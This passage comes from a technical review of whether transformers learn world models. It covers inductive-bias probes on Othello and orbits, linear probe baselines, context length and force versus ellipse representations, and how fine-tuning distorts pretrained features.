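Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group together boards with the same legal next moves. The transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for different boards that allowed the same moves and 0.63 for boards that allowed different ones. The gap was in the same direction for all the networks and both tasks. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the board itself, the predicted board was often wrong but still allowed exactly the right moves. This makes sense for a network that has learned only to predict the next move, because distinguishing between boards in any other way wouldn't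 improve its score.

However, two boards with the same legal moves now can lead to different legal moves later, so a network that predicts moves well must represent much of the board. The earlier probes and edits of Othello transformers confirm that they do. A network can therefore represent the board without using it to generalise from 100 random labels. This may be because it also represents the order of the moves, which fine-tuning could use to separate move lists that lead to the same board, much as the bad student's readout separated two time steps in the same state.

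The two measures also depend heavily on the number of examples. As the number rose from 10 to 500, the trained transformer's R-IB in Othello fell from 0.86 to 0.58 while its D-IB rose from 0.36 to 0.85. No single number is right, so networks can be compared fairly only if they received the same number of examples.

It is also unclear how well the measures predict useful learning. Vafa and colleagues trained the networks on three outputs that depend on the board in a simple way, such as which colour has more discs. On that task the pretrained transformer was right 95.6% of the time and its untrained copy 75.4%, although the untrained copy had better scores on the inductive bias probe. Across networks, they report correlations of 0.46 to 0.97 between performance on the three tasks and the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB), and conclude that networks with a stronger bias towards the board learn such outputs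 better. But they omit the signs of the correlations. Recalculating them from the published scores shows that networks with a higher ratio had a higher loss on all three tasks, with or without the untrained copies, which contradicts that conclusion.

### Force or ellipse?

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure on orbits to how Vafa and colleagues encoded position. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own list of initially random numbers. At the start of training, the numbers for two neighbouring bins were therefore as unrelated as those for bins at opposite ends of the range.

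In the trained network, a linear probe recovered the coordinate from a bin's numbers with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit turned into four blurred clusters. The network could still distinguish the bins, so it retained the planet's position, but it poorly represented which positions are close together. This makes it hard to calculate the distance r and therefore the force. It probably explains only part of the failure, because the probe examined the network's input layer and later layers could have built a better representation.

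In tests on simple waves, Liu and colleagues found that doubling the number of bins multiplied the probe's shortfall, 1 − R², by about 2.5, while doubling the training data divided it by about 2.2. They then trained transformers directly on the coordinates of a single planet, without bins. Small errors now built up quickly when the network predicted many steps ahead, but adding noise to the past positions during training largely fixed this.

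A good map alone did not lead to a precise representation of force. This depended mainly on the context length, the number of past positions that the network can use. If the time step Δt is short, Newtonian mechanics gives the next position as

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + Δt² a(t)

where r(t) is the position and a(t) the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. A network that receives only two positions has to calculate something like a(t) to predict well. A network that receives 100 can instead fit a curve through them and continue it.

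Liu and colleagues probed both kinds of network for the force and for the shape of the orbit. They described the shape by the lengths of the ellipse's two half-axes and by a vector that points toward the place where the planet is closest to the sun and is longer for more elongated orbits.

| Variable | Probe's R² with 2 past positions | Probe's R² with 100 past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
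| Shape of the ellipse | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with 100 positions predicted the planet's path better, probably because fitting a curve to many points averages out noise. Anyone who chose between the two networks by held-out accuracy would therefore pick the one from which the force can be decoded less precisely.

### What the force and ellipse probes establish

Liu and colleagues call the short-context network Newtonian and the long-context one Keplerian, and suggest that only a Newtonian network could handle situations far from its training data. In these simulations, though, the ellipse is also a correct description. A planet that orbits one sun under Newton's law follows an exact ellipse, and because the sun's gravity always had the same strength, the ellipse, the planet's position and its direction of travel are enough to calculate its whole future path. The ellipse is less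 general, since it would no longer describe the path if a second large body came close. Testing both networks on such systems would show whether the difference matters.

Because the sun's gravity never varied, the force depended only on the planet's current position, which both networks receive as input. The probe therefore tests whether a network makes a particular nonlinear function of its input linearly readable. On orbits like these, a linear function of the position would explain less than a tenth of the variance in each component of the force, so the networks' nonlinear units must contribute, though untrained units are also nonlinear.

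In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) scrambled two random numbers with a fixed nonlinear function and passed the result through untrained networks. Once the networks had about 100 hidden units, a linear probe could recover the two numbers with an R² close to 1. Linear probes can also do well on untrained networks when the inputs are realistic. In *RigidBench* (2026), a test of video-generating models, a linear probe for an object's position did nearly as well on an untrained network as on trained ones, but only at one of the noise levels tested.

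Liu and colleagues report no untrained baseline for the force, so an R² of 0.9 could reflect a partly learned force or no learning at all. Each context length needs its own baseline. With three or more positions, one can estimate the planet's acceleration one step earlier as

[r(t) − 2r(t − Δt) + r(t − 2Δt)] / Δt²

This is a weighted sum of inputs, so a linear probe might find a good approximation to the force in the long-context network even before training. The probe can't use that shortcut with only two positions, which makes the R² of 0.999 more impressive, but a baseline would still be useful.

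Kutluozen and colleagues also propose running the prediction in reverse, to measure how much of the hidden activity's variance the variable linearly explains. In networks with 1,024 hidden units, the two numbers the networks were trained to output explained about 20% of the variance before training and 78% after, or 99% with a penalty on large weights. The ordinary probe could hardly distinguish these networks. For the orbits, the reverse test would show whether force dominates the short-context network's activity or is one of many things a probe can find there, but not whether the network uses the force.

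### When fine-tuning changes the representation

Vafa and colleagues' results could also arise because fine-tuning damaged the representation it was supposed to test. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that this can happen even in linear networks. Fine-tuning changes how the hidden units respond to the directions of input found in the new examples, but not to other directions. The new readout then fits the changed responses but not the unchanged ones.

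For example, take a network whose only hidden unit computes x₁ + x₂, and teach it the new output 2(x₁ + x₂) using examples in which x₂ is always 0. If we freeze the hidden unit and fit only the readout, the readout weight becomes 2 and the network is right for every input. If we instead start the readout at 0 and train all the weights in very small steps, the hidden unit becomes 1.6x₁ + x₂ and the readout weight becomes 1.25. The output is then 2x₁ + 1.25x₂, which fits every example but is wrong whenever x₂ isn't 0, so the network fails the test even though it started with exactly the right hidden variable.

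Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues found the same pattern in image classifiers on ten pairs of datasets. Fine-tuning the whole network gave higher average accuracy than fitting only a new readout on familiar kinds of images (85% against 83%), but lower accuracy on unfamiliar kinds (59% against 66%). Fitting the readout first and then fine-tuning the whole network avoided most of this loss, because the hidden layers changed less.

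*The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the orbit experiment with this problem in mind. Linear probes on the frozen network recovered the inverse-square relation between force and distance, with correlations above 0.9 on systems outside the training range. After fine-tuning, the correlation could fall to about 0.05. The deeper layers had changed a lot, and the network now relied on constants such as mass instead of quantities that vary, such as distance and speed. This fits the formulas of Vafa and colleagues that contained a mass but no distance.

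Fine-tuning can also make a representation look better than it was. Internò and colleagues tested networks that had failed to learn to predict a simulated supernova. After fine-tuning, the networks still estimated the gas's internal energy fairly accurately, because they could learn to do so during the test.

These findings weaken the case that the orbit network had no representation of force. They matter less to the question Vafa and colleagues set out to answer, which was how a model learns new tasks, not what its frozen layers contain. A representation that fine-tuning destroys may be of little use to people who plan to fine-tune the model. To find out what the model had learned before fine-tuning, it is better to freeze its hidden layers, as Dabholkar and Barak did.

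The two questions can have different answers for the same model. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained a transformer on seven geometric tasks about 5,075 real cities, such as calculating the distance between two cities. The transformer received only code numbers for the cities, never their coordinates, but its hidden activity formed a recognisable map of the world. Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned the transformer on examples that included them.

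After fine-tuning on angles between cities, the transformer could also use the invented cities in the other tasks, but after fine-tuning on distances it could use them only for distances. Park also fine-tuned on pairs of tasks and located the invented cities with a linear probe trained on real ones. The errors were nearly ten times larger when one of the two tasks was distance. A transformer trained with the invented cities from the beginning placed them as accurately as any others, so their mid-ocean location does not explain the errors.
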